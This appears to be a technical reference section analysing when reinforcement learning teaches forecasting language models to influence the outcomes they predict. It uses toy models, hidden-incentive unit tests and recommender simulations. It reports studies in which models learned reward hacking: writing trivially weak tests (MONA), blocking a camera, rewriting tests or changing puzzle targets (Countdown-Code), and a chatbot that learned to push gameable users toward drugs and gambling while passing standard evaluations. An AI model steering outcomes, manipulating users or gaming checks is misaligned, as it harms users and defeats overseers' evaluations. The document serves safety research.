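Amit Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* tests how well a language model can learn from random outcomes. Levy used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the exact answer. In the randomized version, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and drew a yes/no outcome from it. If the answer was 60, he scored the model against 100 with 60% probability and against 0 otherwise. The third version rewarded only the correct format, so the model got no information about the answers.

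Levy then checked how often the model gave the original answer. After 512 problems, the regular version was right about 75% of the time and the format-only version about 67.5%. The randomized version averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. So in most runs, learning from random outcomes was no better than learning only the format.

The result depended heavily on the random seed that decided the outcomes. Levy's first two runs differed only in this seed. In one run, the randomized model did nearly as well as the regular model, and in the other it was close to the format-only model.

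GRPO sampled 16 responses per problem, so the model's responses, about 8,200 in total, were based on only 512 random draws. Rollouts on a live question also share one outcome, so the 400 samples in the formula have to come from about 400 different questions.

Levy's experiment probably overstates the problem for larger runs. He used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which he says in a later note weakens his results on outcome-based training. Turtel and colleagues removed the division, trained on at least 10,000 outcomes and did improve their model's forecasts. But better forecasting is easier to learn than steering, because the model can improve on every question, whereas steering has an effect only when the model has a way to influence the outcome and happens to use it.

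In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus ended up answering 50% to every question, and a model that does this gains nothing from steering. Levy thinks the outcomes were too noisy for training at that scale.

### When steering costs more than it earns

So far, steering has cost nothing in episodes where it can't work. Suppose it lowers the reward there by c, perhaps because the model also exaggerates its forecast or spends part of a limited response on a message to readers. If the learner can't tell influenceable episodes from others, it steers equally often in both, and steering grows only if

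ρΔ > (1 − ρ)c

With ρ = 1% and Δ = 0.04, the left side is 0.0004, so c has to stay below about 0.0004. Forecasting 0.9 when the true chance is 0.8 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01, which is 25 times the limit. A habit of shifting forecasts by 2 percentage points from the honest value cancels the whole gain. For a habit with c = 0.01 to be worthwhile, one episode in five would have to be influenceable.

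The limit is much looser if the learner can roughly recognize where steering works. Suppose it steers only when a question contains some cue, such as the words "Will she say". If c is 0.01, steering on this cue has a net benefit when the cue is at least 25 times as common in influenceable episodes as in others. The wording of mention markets might well be that distinctive. Adding resolved questions to a live training run would lower ρ, but this could remove the net benefit of steering only if the model couldn't distinguish the resolved questions from the live ones.

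If steering loses more than it gains, training removes it slowly. With ρ = 1%, Δ = 0.04 and c = 0.01, a steering rollout loses 0.0095 on average. But steering is rare, so the learner seldom samples it, and the steering rate would take about 420,000 rollouts to fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. A model that starts with a slight tendency to steer can therefore finish training with nearly the same tendency.

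### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In the two-action model, the learner then maximizes

πΔ − β × KL(π, π0)

where β is the size of the penalty. The slope of the KL term is the difference between the current log-odds x and the starting log-odds x0. The gain and the penalty balance when Δ = β(x − x0), or

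x = x0 + Δ/β

So the penalty lets the odds of steering grow by a factor of e^(Δ/β) and no further. With β = 0.005 and π0 = 0.001, the steering rate settles at these values:

| Average gain from steering | Growth in the odds | Final steering rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1.08 times | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 times | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 55 times | 5% |
| 0.04 | 2,980 times | 75% |

The first and last rows could describe the same training data. If 1% of episodes are influenceable and the learner can't recognize them, its average gain is at most 0.0004, and the penalty almost eliminates steering. If it can recognize them, the gain in those episodes is 0.04, and it ends up steering in three-quarters of them.

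A very long run would end at these values. The penalty doesn't make steering samples more frequent, so reaching them would take at least as long as in the earlier table. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps comparing the model with its original version. If the developer instead replaced the comparison model with the latest version every time the steering rate settled, the odds of steering could grow by the same factor after each replacement. At a gain of 0.0004, about 86 replacements would bring the steering rate to one half.

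*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives a similar formula for GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. It proves that the success rate settles above its starting value, so the penalty limits growth without reversing it. In this formula, the gain also depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can make the same β much weaker. In the earlier example with four rollouts, the division raised the benefit of steering from 0.0225 to about 0.17. With β = 0.005, the final steering rate would be about 8% without the division and almost 100% with it.

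### What else the model is learning

A model in training learns many things at once, and some of them may hinder it from learning to steer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and no sampling noise, because the learner knows the exact average rewards. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the learner was close to the best policy after 100 updates. With those probabilities swapped, it first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

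Shang, Strauss and colleagues explain why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). The direct push on an output is its probability times its advantage, so a common output with a moderate advantage grows faster than a rare one with a large advantage. As the common output becomes more probable, the average reward rises and the rare output becomes even rarer. They proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

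They also found this in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other and the model got half the reward for following just one, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could then work better, although in other cases the model learned both with partial rewards.

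A forecasting model can usually improve most easily through better calibration or better use of the news. These improvements could crowd out steering if the model had to steer instead of forecasting carefully, for example by making a wild claim that someone might act on. They are less likely to crowd out a persuasive paragraph that follows a careful forecast, since the model can do both. Shang and colleagues similarly found that a mediocre output doesn't necessarily hinder a better one if the model represents the two in similar ways.

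Similarity can also make steering more common without a reward for influence. In the model that Shang and colleagues use, every output also gets a push from the outputs it resembles. A steering output with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.04 contributes 0.00004 to its own push. An ordinary output with a probability of 0.3, an advantage of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.1 to the steering output adds 0.0003, more than seven times as much. If the ordinary output's advantage is negative, it pushes against steering instead. So for rare behavior, these side effects could easily matter more than the behavior's own results.

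Another of their theorems gives limited support to the view that rare steering is harmless, because its guarantee covers only a short training time. If two reward functions differ only on outputs that are very unlikely at the start, the policies trained on them stay close together for a limited time. The first could be the reward the developer intended, and the second the same reward plus 0.04 for steering. For a steering rate of 0.1% and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the guarantee lasts for a training time of about 0.6, while the steering rate would take about 13,000 in the same units to reach one half. The long wait in the two-action model is a better reason to expect little change.

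### Methods that protect rare successes

Researchers who train language models on math and programming often worry about the opposite problem. They want the model to learn from rare correct solutions, which ordinary training may waste.

GRPO already gives such solutions extra weight. Mroueh shows that if a share p of rollouts succeed and the reward is 0 or 1, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). At a success rate of 0.1%, the advantage would be about 32. In practice, GRPO calculates p from the group, so a single success gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four rollouts and 3.87 in a group of 16.

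This helps only if the group contains a success. With a steering rate of 0.1%, a group of four contains no steering 99.6% of the time. In the two-action model, such a group has no effect on the steering rate, because its advantages add up to zero. When groups miss rare correct answers, training can neglect those answers in favor of common ones. *F-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by multiplying each question's advantages by an additional weight.

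*R³L* (2026) points to a different problem. On hard tasks, most rollouts fail, and their updates can overwhelm those from the few successes. To counter this, *R³L* multiplies positive advantages by a constant greater than 1. It also drops the KL penalty as unnecessary. If a developer doubled the positive advantages in the two-action model, Δ would rise from 0.04 to 0.06, and the learner would need a third fewer samples to learn steering.

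However, these methods would mostly amplify bold forecasts that came true, few of which would involve any steering. They are designed for rare successes, such as a correct proof in a group where the other rollouts failed. On a live question, a successful rollout stands out from its group only by making a bolder forecast, whether or not it steered the outcome.

### Learners that estimate values

A value-based learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but it typically picks an action at random in a small share of episodes, say 10%, to keep testing the alternatives. With two actions, half of these random picks are steering, so the learner steers in 5% of episodes even when its estimates favor ordinary forecasts. At that rate, it collects 400 steering samples in 8,000 influenceable episodes, while the policy-gradient learner with a starting rate of 0.1% needs about 99,000.

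This advantage depends on having few actions to choose from. With 100 actions, random picks would produce steering in only 0.1% of episodes, so collecting 400 samples would take 400,000 episodes. A language model has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, and choosing words at random would almost never produce a coherent message. Turtel et al. and Han et al. used policy-gradient methods, so these numbers don't describe their models.

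A value-based learner also needs about 400 samples to distinguish steering from luck. With q = 0.5 and a forecast of 0.9, the average reward is −0.41 for an ordinary rollout and −0.37 for a steering one. If the learner averages the rewards from all its visits to an action, the standard error after n visits is about 0.4/√n, so the gap of 0.04 is two standard errors after 400 visits.

The learner can switch to steering long before that. Once steering has the higher estimated score, its share of picks jumps from 5% to 95% in a single step. The first steering sample has a 55% chance of scoring −0.01, which would put steering far ahead. The learner would then steer almost all the time, and its estimate would quickly fall toward the average of about −0.37. A low first score takes longer to correct, since the learner returns to steering only through random picks.

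Many value-based learners use a constant step size instead of a full average, so recent results always count more. With a step size of 0.1, each estimate fluctuates by about 0.09 around its true value, more than twice the gap between the two actions. If the learner tried both actions equally often, steering would have the higher estimate only about 62% of the time, no matter how long training lasted. The step size would have to be about 0.0025 for the gap to be twice the random variation in the difference between the estimates. A learner with a large constant step size can therefore switch to steering and back several times, so checking its estimates once gives only weak evidence of whether steering earns more reward.

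| | Policy gradient | Value-based |
|---|---|---|
| Where early steering samples come from | The starting model's own steering rate | Random picks, divided among all actions |
| Samples for an effect of 5 points to stand clear of luck | About 400 | About 400 if it averages all visits |
| How steering spreads | By about 1% per steering sample at first | In a jump once its estimate leads |
| After a run of bad luck | It steers less, so recovery is slower | Random picks continue at the same rate |

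### Replaying and overwriting rare samples

Value-based learners can store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) shows how much the order of replay can matter, using a toy problem called Blind Cliffwalk. At every step, the learner chooses between a right and a wrong action. The wrong one ends the attempt, and only reaching the end earns a reward. With 16 steps, a learner choosing at random succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts, so the stored experiences contain very few successes and many nearly identical failures. Two value-based learners used the same stored experiences, but the one that replayed them in an ideal order learned exponentially faster than the one that replayed them at random.

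A policy-gradient learner without such a memory has to keep producing the successful sequence itself. On the same toy problem, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that training effort grows exponentially with the number of steps for conventional methods, but only quadratically when the learner has a demonstration.

The ideal order is unknown in practice, so real systems replay the experiences with the most surprising results. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) also gives priority to the steps that led up to a surprising result. For a forecasting agent, those steps could include an email it sent long before it stated its probability.

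But in Blind Cliffwalk, one success proves that the sequence works, whereas one good score on a forecasting question may be luck, and replaying it a hundred times adds no evidence. If the learner counted each replay as a new visit, it would confidently estimate steering's average score at −0.01 when the true average is −0.37. With replay, the learner can steer fewer times and still remember that steering scored well, but it still needs 400 separate outcomes to find out whether steering scores well on average.

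Choosing which experiences to repeat can also distort the average. *FIRE* (2022), a method for deciding when to move computing tasks between servers, has to learn about rare server failures. Its simulator produces failures more often than they really occur, and the algorithm gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose a developer used the same method for influenceable episodes, raising their share from 1% to 50% in simulation. Each would get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other episode would get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The learner would see many more cases in which steering can work and still estimate the average value of steering correctly. This requires a simulator in which the developer controls how often episodes are influenceable, which isn't possible with live questions.

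The calculations for value-based learners also assume a separate estimate for each action, as in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for many actions, so learning about ordinary forecasts can overwrite what it learned from a rare steering sample. Suppose that changing the estimate for either action changes the other by 90% as much. A lucky steering sample then raises the steering estimate by 0.04 and the ordinary estimate by 0.036. The next few hundred ordinary episodes correct the ordinary estimate, which lowers the steering estimate by 0.9 × 0.036 = 0.0324. Only 0.0076 of the original 0.04 remains, so the network would need about five times as many steering samples as a table to reach the same lead.

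## Unit tests of which learning algorithms pick up an available influence

Comparing whole models can reward influence that ordinary training ignores. Krueger and colleagues tested this in small environments they call unit tests, after the short programs software developers use to check one function at a time. They describe these tests as the first published method for testing experimentally whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals an incentive.

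In both unit tests, every step gives the learner a chance to make the next step easier, so ρ is 100%. The benefit comes one step later, but the learner's reward covers only the present step. Training should therefore not reinforce the influence in a learner that gives no weight to later steps. If such a learner picks up the influence anyway, it fails the test.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

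The first test uses supervised learning. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is (0, 0). The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case it is exactly zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ² is 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. A learner that always predicts (0, 0) has an expected loss of 2 at every step. One that always predicts (0, 0.51) adds 0.51² ≈ 0.26 to its expected loss at every step because its second prediction is 0.51 away from the mean. Its expected loss is 2.26 at the first step but 1.26 at each later step, because the first number no longer varies. After two steps, its total expected loss is 3.52, compared with 4 for the learner that predicts (0, 0).

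Gradient descent gets no signal about this benefit. The slope of the squared error in the second prediction is 2(ŷ₂ − y₂), where ŷ₂ is the prediction and y₂ is the actual number. This slope depends only on the present step, and on average it pulls the prediction back to zero. In the experiments, plain gradient descent almost never learned to use the influence.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

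The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player is the learner's own previous action. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. If the last action was to cooperate, a learner that defects four times gets +½, −½, −½ and −½, a total of −1. A learner that instead cooperates four more times gets 0 each time.

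The learner can't see its previous action, and its whole policy is a single number that determines how often it defects. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and gave future rewards no weight. Cooperating with probability c lowers the learner's expected reward for the present step by c/2, whatever it did before. REINFORCE therefore reduces c, and the learners almost always ended up defecting, which passes the test.

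### Copying the best of several learners

Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, it ranks them and replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. It then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' weights as well as their settings, PBT can select directly for a behavior. An earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, warned that adding an outer process like this to online training can create a hidden incentive.

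With PBT, learners often failed both tests, even though the ranking used only their score on the last step of each interval. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because they give PBT more chances to copy such a learner.

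Ranking learners by a single reward may seem as short-sighted as REINFORCE. But a learner's previous action came from almost the same policy as its present one. If it has been cooperating with probability c, its expected reward is

c − c/2 − ½ = (c − 1)/2

The score increases from −½ for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. REINFORCE compares the two actions given the same past, in which case defecting scores higher, whereas PBT compares learners with different pasts, and those that have been cooperating score higher.

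In the supervised test, random variation in the targets probably produces learners with a high second prediction, which PBT can then copy. With a learning rate of 0.5, which is within the experiments' starting range of 0.01 to 1, one update moves the second prediction to the latest target, and that target is above 0.5 about 31% of the time. Gradient descent would soon pull such a prediction back toward zero, but PBT may copy the learner first. This explanation is this reference's own.

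Krueger and colleagues also replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward over each interval. This loop led to cooperation only if the interval was longer than one step, so that the total could include the delayed benefit. PBT led to cooperation even with one-step intervals. The researchers attribute PBT's result to the correlation between a learner's current policy and its last action.

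They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and an interval of one step. If one learner switches to defecting, it gets +½ while the others get 0, so PBT replaces one of the others with a copy of the defector. At the next step the copy gets +½, but the original has defected twice in a row and gets −½. Continuing the example by hand shows that both defectors get −½ at the third step while the cooperators get 0, so PBT starts to replace the defectors. After the fifth step, all five learners are cooperators again.

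### Why Q-learning kept cooperating

Q-learning, a value-based method, sometimes failed the reward test even without an outer loop. The learner tested averages all its past rewards for each action and picks an action at random in 10% of steps. Although future rewards again had no weight, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues present in detail.

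Each estimate combines rewards from both rows of the table, because the learner can't see its previous action. If both rows were equally common, the average would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But it tends to repeat its last action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection often follows defection and earns −½.

This keeps the learner cooperating. Suppose, for example, that it has cooperated 900 times with an average reward of −0.0500 and defected 100 times with an average of −0.0540. It has just cooperated, and now it defects at random.

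| Step | Action | Reward | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects at random | +½ | −0.0500 | −0.0485 |
| 2 | Defects because that estimate is higher | −½ | −0.0500 | −0.0529 |
| 3 | Cooperates because that estimate is higher | −1 | −0.0511 | −0.0529 |

The learner then goes back to cooperating, and gets a reward of 0 each time, until its next random defection. The estimate for defecting is based on few samples, so a single bad result can push it back below the estimate for cooperating.

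By this reference's calculation, if the pattern continues, each cycle has on average about 19 cooperations, one random defection and 1.2 deliberate ones. The learner then cooperates 89% of the time, and both estimates settle near −0.05. Krueger and colleagues found estimates of around −0.07 in the failed runs. In the calculated cycle, about a tenth of actions are defections, but more than half of those come right after another defection.

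REINFORCE avoids this mistake because it uses each reward once, to update the policy that produced it. While the policy is fixed, each action is independent of the last, so a learner that cooperates now is no more likely to have cooperated before. Q-learning, by contrast, averages rewards from periods when it mostly cooperated with rewards from periods when it mostly defected.

The failure also depended on an unusual starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an artificial memory of a defection that earned −½ and set its previous action to cooperation. This start led to failure in 10 of 30 runs, whereas the learner always learned to defect without a start of this kind. It was still cooperating when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they haven't proved that it would cooperate forever.

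*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a similar pattern in two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which the paper calls spontaneous coupling. Once they start defecting, they rarely try cooperating, so their estimates of cooperation's value hardly change and can later lead them to cooperate again. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), this happens at moderate rates of random exploration, and above a certain rate the cooperation disappears.

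A theoretical result helps explain why the learner in the unit test keeps switching. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes work by Bell and colleagues on environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy. They showed that value-based learners can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, meaning that following it makes some other action look better. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable in the unit test, because a learner that always cooperates could get ½ instead of 0 by defecting. The learner can therefore keep returning to cooperation without settling on it.

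### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests give the learner little to learn besides the available influence. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a recommender can improve its accuracy either by learning what users like or by changing the users. There are ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses which article to put on top, and the user clicks on an article.

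The choice makes users of that type visit more often in later steps if the top article interests them, and it increases their interest in the article's topic. Suppose a type makes up 10% of visitors and has an interest of 0.5 in the articles it sees. Each visit raises its loyalty score by 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. If nothing else changes, this type makes up 33% of visitors after 100 such visits.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, and ran each trial with and without PBT, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In most cases, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

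At the same accuracy, PBT caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders can benefit from the influence. The results also required all types of users to be about equally common at the start, and the mix of users to change faster than their interests.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. In their version, even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more change because they showed the same topics more often. A change in users' interests therefore doesn't prove that training rewarded the recommender for causing it.

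### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive benefits from its influence. If there are more copies than steps between PBT's rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking.

If a learner that always cooperates and one that always defects each stay in their own environment, they get 0 and −½ per step, respectively, and PBT copies the cooperator. If they swap environments after every step, the cooperator always acts where the defector has just defected and gets −1, while the defector always acts where the cooperator has just cooperated and gets +½, so PBT copies the defector.

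In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and one-step intervals, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. The copies start with the same users, who then change in different ways, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues found that without PBT, swapping mainly slowed learning, and with PBT, it made little difference to the changes in users. In the later simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping made users' interests change more slowly at first but more in the end, which they explain by the fact that it also made the recommenders more accurate.

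Farquhar and colleagues changed the score instead. In one version of their method, PBT ranks recommenders by how well they would have done if users still had their original interests, so changing those interests doesn't improve a recommender's rank. This reduced the change in interests with little loss of accuracy, but it couldn't prevent the change that accurate recommendations cause by themselves. Keeping forecasts sealed until the event is over serves the same purpose for a forecasting model.

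### Tests with language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the unit tests' designers, discusses how to apply the reward test to language models. The test evaluates learning algorithms, not trained models, and describing the game in a prompt would leave it unclear whether the model had understood the goal. The post therefore favors fine-tuning a model on the game with rewards for the present step only. It reports no results.

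*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed benefits in a more realistic task. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the first step credit for the second step's reward, and the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. When each step got credit only for its own reward, the model still tried such tests during training but didn't learn to prefer them, and its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

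The MONA method can add an overseer's judgment of how useful a step will be later to that step's reward. When another experiment replaced this judgment with the actual result of letting a fixed model finish the task, the unwanted strategy returned. Giving credit only for the present step's reward therefore doesn't help if that reward depends on later results.

They also tested the method in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data they released and found that agents used this exploit in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA. Heath also found no camera-blocking in new runs with trained models as overseers, but even the best of these agents completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data. The new runs lasted at most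 3,072 training steps instead of about a million, so the agents may not have trained long enough to learn the exploit.

### From the unit tests to forecasting

The good results for REINFORCE don't apply to steering on live questions, because that steering can affect the same rollout's reward. The unit tests cover influence that increases later rewards. For example, a forecast published this week might change readers' habits and make next month's questions easier to predict. If the trainer scores each question separately, GRPO gives this week's rollout no credit for that.

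A developer could still reward the delayed benefit by comparing versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions each publish forecasts for a different group of readers over several months, and the developer repeatedly copies the most accurate one. A version whose early forecasts made its later questions easier would have an advantage, even if no gradient step rewarded the influence. But if all versions forecast the same events, easier questions would help the other versions too.

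Context swapping would rotate the versions among the groups of readers, so the benefit of an early forecast would often go to the next version. But a version would still be rewarded for influencing the outcome of the question it is currently forecasting, and rotation might stop working if the groups became too different.

The unit tests also make influence much easier to learn than it would be in forecasting. The learner's policy is only one or two numbers, every attempt at influence succeeds, and in the reward test a constant cooperator gets ½ more per step than a constant defector. In the earlier example, where the model can influence 1% of episodes and steering gains 0.04 in each, a model that steers at every opportunity gains only 0.0004 per question on average.

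By this reference's calculation, such a gain would be very hard to detect by comparing versions. Suppose the Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question and each version forecasts a separate set of 500 questions. Chance would then typically shift a version's average score by about 0.009, or 22 times the gain from steering. Each version would need about two million questions for the gain to reach two standard errors of the difference between two versions. But if 30% of episodes were influenceable, the upper figure assumed earlier for agents that can post or transact, the gain would be 0.012 and each version would need only about 2,200 questions.

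## Two language-model experiments in which a rare exploit was learned

In the unit tests, every step gave the learner a chance to exert influence, whereas live forecasting questions seldom do. Two experiments with language models, neither about forecasting, show that a model can learn an exploit even when the users who reward it or the examples of it are rare. In the first, as few as 2% of a chatbot's users rewarded manipulation. In the second, about 1.2% of the examples shown to models before reinforcement learning contained cheating.

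### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one environment, the chatbot acts as a therapist in an app, and its users face temptations on 12 topics, such as gambling, smoking and theft. Some users want it to talk them out of the bad habit. Others, whom the researchers call gameable, give it better ratings when it encourages the habit.

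In each training iteration, the current chatbot answers a new set of users, each played by a second language model that rates the answer from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, the lowest-rated sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest are not used in the update. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, then makes the thumbs-up answers more likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely. The updated chatbot answers the next set of users, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

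The chatbot could tell the users apart by their profiles, which the app presented as its memory of earlier conversations. A gameable user's profile might mention that they depended too much on the chatbot's guidance, while other profiles described people who made their own decisions. In one comparison, a fictional restaurant owner had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to take a small hit when his profile had the gameable traits, and suggested exercise or meditation when it had the other traits.

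| Share of gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% | The chatbot encouraged harmful plans within a few iterations, although it had started out almost entirely harmless |
| 50% | It learned to tell users apart by several other cues, including their favorite color |
| 10% | It gave the restaurant owner opposite advice depending on his traits |
| 2% | It encouraged gameable users and gave the others sensible advice |

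According to a companion post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the chatbot treated them. When the share was 2%, the chatbot scored the same on general tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

### About 38 exploitable conversations per iteration

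The paper's appendix lists 160 starting points per environment in each iteration. If this means 160 for each of the 12 topics, an iteration had 1,920 conversations, which roughly fits the "thousands" mentioned in the post. With 2% of users gameable, about 38 of those conversations would have been with gameable users, or about three per topic. This estimate and the others in this part are this reference's own.

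The researchers generated 3,200 starting points for each topic and type of user and never reused one within a run. With about 157 ordinary users per topic in each iteration, these would last 20 iterations. The chatbot therefore met at most about 770 gameable users in a run, and fewer if the ratings leveled off sooner. In the two-action model, a learner needed about 790 steering samples to raise its steering rate from 0.1% to 50%. The chatbot had at most a similar number of opportunities to learn its exploit, and it didn't use all of them.

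The way KTO's training examples were selected probably helped. Only 240 conversations per iteration got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If ratings were unrelated to user type, about five of those would have been with gameable users. But the original chatbot discouraged bad habits, which gameable users dislike, so many of the 38 conversations with gameable users may have been among the 120 that got a thumbs-down. If all of them were, gameable users made up 2% of the conversations but 16% of the training examples. Forecasting has no such advantage, because a very good or very bad score usually means that a bold forecast was right or wrong.

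The post argues that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. This agrees with the two-action model as long as the learner can recognize its opportunities. If the number matters more, 2% won't always be enough. With 100 conversations per iteration instead of 1,920, the chatbot would have met only two gameable users in each iteration.

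### When the chatbot had less to go on

Williams and colleagues worried that describing a user as gullible came too close to telling the chatbot whom to manipulate, so they tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this arbitrary cue faster than the original, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

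The chatbot was worse at telling users apart when the cues were weak. With no profile and messages that barely hinted at the type of user, it struggled after one message but had no trouble after two. In another version, both types of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

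That would be too imprecise when opportunities are rare. If the chatbot distinguished users equally well when 2% were gameable, only about 7% of its harmful answers would go to gameable users, by this reference's calculation. To meet the break-even condition for steering, harmful answers would have to gain about 13 times as much with a gameable user as they lose with anyone else. Williams and colleagues also expect the share of gameable users to matter when the chatbot is unsure whom it is talking to. They tested the weak cues only at 50%, so the result at 2% was shown only for users whose profiles revealed that they were gameable.

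The experiment has no real users. The researchers instructed the rating model to reward encouragement, so the results show how training affects a model when its users are gameable, but not how many real users are.

### Cheating on a number puzzle

Later work moved from simulated users to tasks in which a program can check for the exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle. In one example, the model must combine 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each exactly once, to reach 57. The model receives two short Python files, one for its answer and one with the test that checks it, and has to return both. Training rewards the model when the test passes and the format is right.

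The reward for passing the test is a proxy for what the researchers want, which is a correct solution. The model can get this reward without solving the puzzle by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the numbers. One model stopped trying to reach 57 and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The researchers identify correct solutions with a separate arithmetic check that isn't used in training.

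Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, they kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, including about 190 successful cheats (about 1.2%). They then trained the models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per puzzle. For comparison, they also ran GRPO on the models without fine-tuning them first.

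| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | After fine-tuning with 1.2% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Didn't learn to cheat | Cheated in 96% of final answers |
| Qwen3-8B | Didn't learn to cheat | Cheated in over 96%, but took longer to start |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to cheat | Learned to cheat |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Didn't learn to cheat | Stayed near zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Cheated in about 60% of final answers | No sustained cheating |
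| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Didn't learn to cheat | No sustained cheating |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Didn't learn to cheat | Stayed below 20% |

After fine-tuning, the models still cheated in almost none of their answers. Among the models that later exploited the test, cheating generally rose sharply within 100 training steps. Some of these models had been solving puzzles correctly but stopped doing so as cheating became more common.

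This 1.2% was the lowest nonzero share of cheats tested. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning. The few cheats therefore led the model to learn the exploit, but the experiment can't show whether 0.1% would have been enough.

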